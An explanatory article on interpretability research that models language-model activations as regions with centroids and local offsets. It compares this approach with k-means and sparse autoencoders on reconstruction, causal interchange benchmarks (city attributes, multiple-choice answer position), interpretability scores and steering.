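Exemplar Partitioning describes an activation only by its region, so it ignores differences between members of the same region. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) adds an *offset* that gives the activation's position within its region. Its model is a *mixture of factor analysers*, a statistical method from the 1990s. In this model, an activation's dominant feature is whatever the centroid of its region represents. Because the centroid and the offset are separate, researchers can test what each contributes. In one set of tests, exchanging centroids alone worked as well as using the whole mixture model for changing facts about a city, but mostly failed to change which position the language model chose in a multiple-choice question.

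### How the model describes an activation

The model writes an activation $x$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $k$ is the region and $\mu_k$ is its centroid, which is the same for every activation in the region. The columns of $W_k$ are a few directions along which activations in that region tend to vary, and the entries of $z$ are how far this activation lies along each. Their product, $W_k z$, is the offset. The noise, $\varepsilon$, is assumed to be independent in each coordinate.

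The model assumes that $z$ and $\varepsilon$ follow normal distributions. Each region is then a bell-shaped cloud, stretched along the directions in $W_k$ and thin in all others. Its covariance is $C_k = W_k W_k^T + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ contains the noise variances. If region $k$ accounts for a share $\pi_k$ of all activations, the probability that $x$ belongs to it is

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, N(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, N(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}$$

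where $N$ is the normal density. The shape of a region therefore matters as well as the distance to its centroid.

Suppose a plane has two equally common regions. Region A has its centroid at (0, 0), with a variance of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Region B has its centroid at (5, 0), with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. The activation (3, 0) is closer to B's centroid, so k-means would assign it to B. But it is displaced from A's centroid along A's long axis, and from B's centroid along B's short axis. Its densities under A and B are in the ratio $e^{-9/20}$ to $e^{-4/2}$, or 0.64 to 0.14, so A gets a probability of 82%. If the noise variance is 1, the best estimate of the offset within A is (2.7, 0), and the model treats the remaining 0.3 as noise.

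Although every region contributes in principle, in proportion to its probability, in practice the description uses only one region's centroid and an offset from it. With ten local directions, the description has eleven dictionary elements (L0 = 11), compared with one for the centroid alone.

The individual directions in $W_k$ have no fixed meaning, because rotating them within the space they span leaves the covariance unchanged. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the local subspace as a whole.

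### Mixtures for Gemma and Llama

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on residual-stream activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. For each layer, they trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local dimensions per region. Each mixture started from k-means centroids, and training then adjusted its centroids, directions and noise to make 100 million activations as probable as possible.

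The offset improves reconstruction considerably. On new activations, the mixtures' squared error was a quarter to a third lower than that of k-means with the same number of regions. At all four layers, a mixture with 1,000 regions and ten local directions in each did at least as well as k-means with 32,000 regions.

Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstructed activations better than the mixtures did in every setting, but their figures show this at only two of the four layers. At the other two, the largest mixture had the lower error.

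### The "National" and film-genre regions

To see what the two parts convey, Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a centroid or along one of the region's directions, and checked which words became more likely to come next. The table shows some of these words for two regions in Llama, one containing activations at the word "National" and the other covering genres of film, television and fiction.

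| Change to the activation | "National" region | Genre region |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the centroid | Association, Institute, Museum | thriller, horror, sitcom |
| Along the first direction | Register, Historic | fantasy, tale, RPG |
| Along the second direction | League, Football, Hockey | sitcom, television, series |
| Along the third direction | Commission, Committee, Congress | detective, espionage, spy |

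The centroid of the first region favours words that often follow "National" in names. The offset distinguishes sports leagues from government bodies and historic registers. When a sentence about American football breaks off after "National", the label "the word *National*" is accurate but omits the information that makes "Football" a better guess than "Museum". In the genre region, the label gives the general subject and the offset narrows it to spy stories or sitcoms. These are selected examples, and Shafran and colleagues warn that a single direction may not always match the main way a region varies.

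Regions like "National" are narrow, containing nearly the same token or phrase throughout, while the genre region is broad. As the number of regions grew, most of Gemma's became narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. So a region's label will often name a token in Gemma and a topic in Llama.

### Changing a city and changing an answer

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether part of an activation carries a particular piece of information that the model uses. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy that part of one prompt's activation into the other's, and check whether the answer changes as it should. The score is the percentage of pairs with the expected answer.

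*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the tasks, which was also used to test Exemplar Partitioning. The task is to change one attribute of a city, here its continent, country or language, without changing the others. In half of the prompts, the question is about the attribute copied from another city, so copying Tokyo's continent to Paris should change the answer to "Asia". In the other half, the question is about something else, and the answer should stay the same.

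The multiple-choice task uses questions that contain their own answers, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four labelled colours. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the model first finds the position of the right colour and then looks up the label at that position. The task tests whether researchers can copy this position pointer without copying the label.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example with two multiple-choice questions. The first has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the right answer is the second, C. The other has options labelled K, B, Q and D, and the right answer is the fourth, D. If we copy the pointer from the other question into the first, the model should answer A, the fourth label in the first question. If it answered D, we would have copied the label instead.

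### Exchanging only the centroids

For these tests, Shafran and colleagues fitted much smaller mixtures to the benchmark's training prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for cities and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. A learned on/off mask selected which centroids and local directions to exchange. In an ablation on Gemma-2-2B, they kept the offsets but allowed the mask to select only centroids, to test whether the centroids alone carry the information that the exchange is meant to change.

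| Exchanged part, Gemma-2-2B | Continent | Language | Country | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids and offsets | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| Centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| SAE latents | 71.7 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 |
| Subspace trained for the task | 84.2 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 92.0 |
| Nothing (estimate) | 62 | 55 | 51 | 33 |

For cities, removing access to the offsets made almost no difference. For multiple choice, the score fell by half.

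The last row helps to interpret these numbers, because some answers are right even if the exchange has no effect. In the multiple-choice task, one of the three kinds of test pair changes the labels but keeps the right answer in the same position. A method that does nothing gets only those pairs right, so it scores 33%. Muratore and Mathis got the same score by exchanging a random subspace. A score of 39% is therefore only slightly better than no effect.

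In RAVEL, an intervention that changes nothing is correct on the half of the prompts that ask about another attribute, and also when the two cities share the attribute. The table estimates this baseline using the scores for exchanging raw coordinates in Gemma's last layer, where changing a city's token can hardly affect the answer any more. Centroids beat the baseline by 24 points on continent, but by only about 9 on language and about 8 on country. On language and country, centroids match the full mixture, but neither does very well. Huang and colleagues found that country and language are hard to separate even with methods trained to do so, which may limit every score in those columns.

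### Why the label works for one task and not the other

The difference probably depends on which properties distinguish the regions. Cities on the same continent tend to share other properties, such as related languages and similar names, so their activations can easily end up in the same regions. The centroids then differ by continent, and swapping them changes the continent. The position of the right answer is unrelated to the question's subject. If the regions group questions by subject or by labels, each region contains all four positions, and its centroid averages over them.

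Suppose each of the four answer positions has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, with weight 4 when the answer is there and 0 otherwise. If the four positions are equally common in every region, every centroid has weights (1, 1, 1, 1) along these directions, so exchanging centroids can't change the position. The offset for an answer in second place is (−1, 3, −1, −1), and for one in fourth place it is (−1, −1, −1, 3). Exchanging the offsets turns (0, 4, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 4), which moves the answer from second to fourth place. The four offsets add up to zero, so three local dimensions are enough to represent them.

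A mixture with enough regions could also give each combination of subject and position its own centroid. The mixtures for this task had up to 250 regions, but the training set contained only 110 questions and altered versions of them. Separate regions for each position might emerge with more data.

Shafran and colleagues also tried a single factor analyser, which has one subspace for all prompts and no division into regions. It matched the mixture on RAVEL, so the regions aren't necessary there, even though their centroids are sufficient. However, it reached only 35% on the multiple-choice task. They conclude that more complex settings need local structure.

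However, the pointer doesn't seem to be local. The trained subspace in the table is the same for every question and scores 92%. Choosing among principal components, which are also the same for every question, gives 77.9%. Muratore and Mathis found that a subspace trained on questions with capital-letter labels also worked perfectly with lowercase ones. The position therefore seems to have its own directions, which apply across questions. The single factor analyser may have missed them because it keeps only the few directions that account for most of the shared variation, and other properties of the questions vary more. If so, the pointer controls the answer but accounts for little of the variation, and a description based on the strongest feature would omit it.

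The 86% score for continent is hard to explain, because it requires the exchange to leave other attributes alone most of the time, yet a region for "Asian cities" would presumably convey something about language too. The mask may help, because it can allow exchanges for some regions and block them for others. The mixture also scores 85% in Gemma's last layer, where methods that edit the city's token should no longer work, so it is not certain that the centroids represent the continent itself. The comparison with SAEs is uneven, because the SAEs learned from general text and the mixtures learned from prompts for these tasks.

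### How interpretable the two parts are

Shafran and colleagues compared how much of each method's description people can understand. They split activations into parts, judged whether each part was interpretable, and calculated the interpretable share of the parts' total length:

$$\text{IF} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{interpretable}} \|v_i\|}{\sum_i \|v_i\|}$$

For a mixture, the parts $v_i$ are the centroid and the offset. For an SAE, they are each active latent's direction multiplied by its weight. The average over 50 activations per method was 0.96 for mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs.

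The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. For an offset, graduate students looked at the ten activations with the most similar local coordinates and the ten with the least similar. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation shared a clear concept with the first group, and that concept was absent or much weaker in the second. For an SAE latent, a language model judged whether an existing description, written automatically from the latent's strongest activations, was relevant to the token in its context. A latent could fail because its description was poor, as with the "coffee" latent that fires on "coffin". Offsets could not fail this way because they had no descriptions written in advance.

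The formula also favours long centroids, and every centroid includes the large component that all residual-stream activations share. Suppose a centroid has length 80 and the offset has length 20. If the label fits the centroid, the score is at least 0.8, even if most of the centroid's length comes from the shared component and has nothing to do with the label. The formula leaves out the part of the activation that the description fails to reconstruct. A fairer comparison would remove the shared component and apply the same test to every part.

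### Concepts that cover several regions

A region's label can also be too specific. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belong to a larger group about emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions and asked a language model how many of the three regions with the nearest centroids shared each region's theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

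The language model could count themes that were related but not identical, and a comparison with randomly chosen regions would make the result easier to interpret. Still, the result suggests that many concepts extend over several neighbouring regions, much as several SAE latents can cover the weekday circle. This supports Tyagi's concern that one region in Exemplar Partitioning may not capture a whole concept.

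Centroids are also useful for steering, which means changing activations to make a model write about a chosen subject. Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a centroid while the model continued the words "I think that", and another language model rated the results for relevance and fluency. In Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for SAE latents. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except in the earlier layer. Prompting the model to discuss the subject worked better than steering with centroids or SAE latents, and so did a supervised steering method.

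In a separate check on Gemma, adding a centroid to the activation instead of moving the activation towards the centroid lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.12. This fits the idea that a centroid represents a location in activation space rather than a direction that can be added anywhere.
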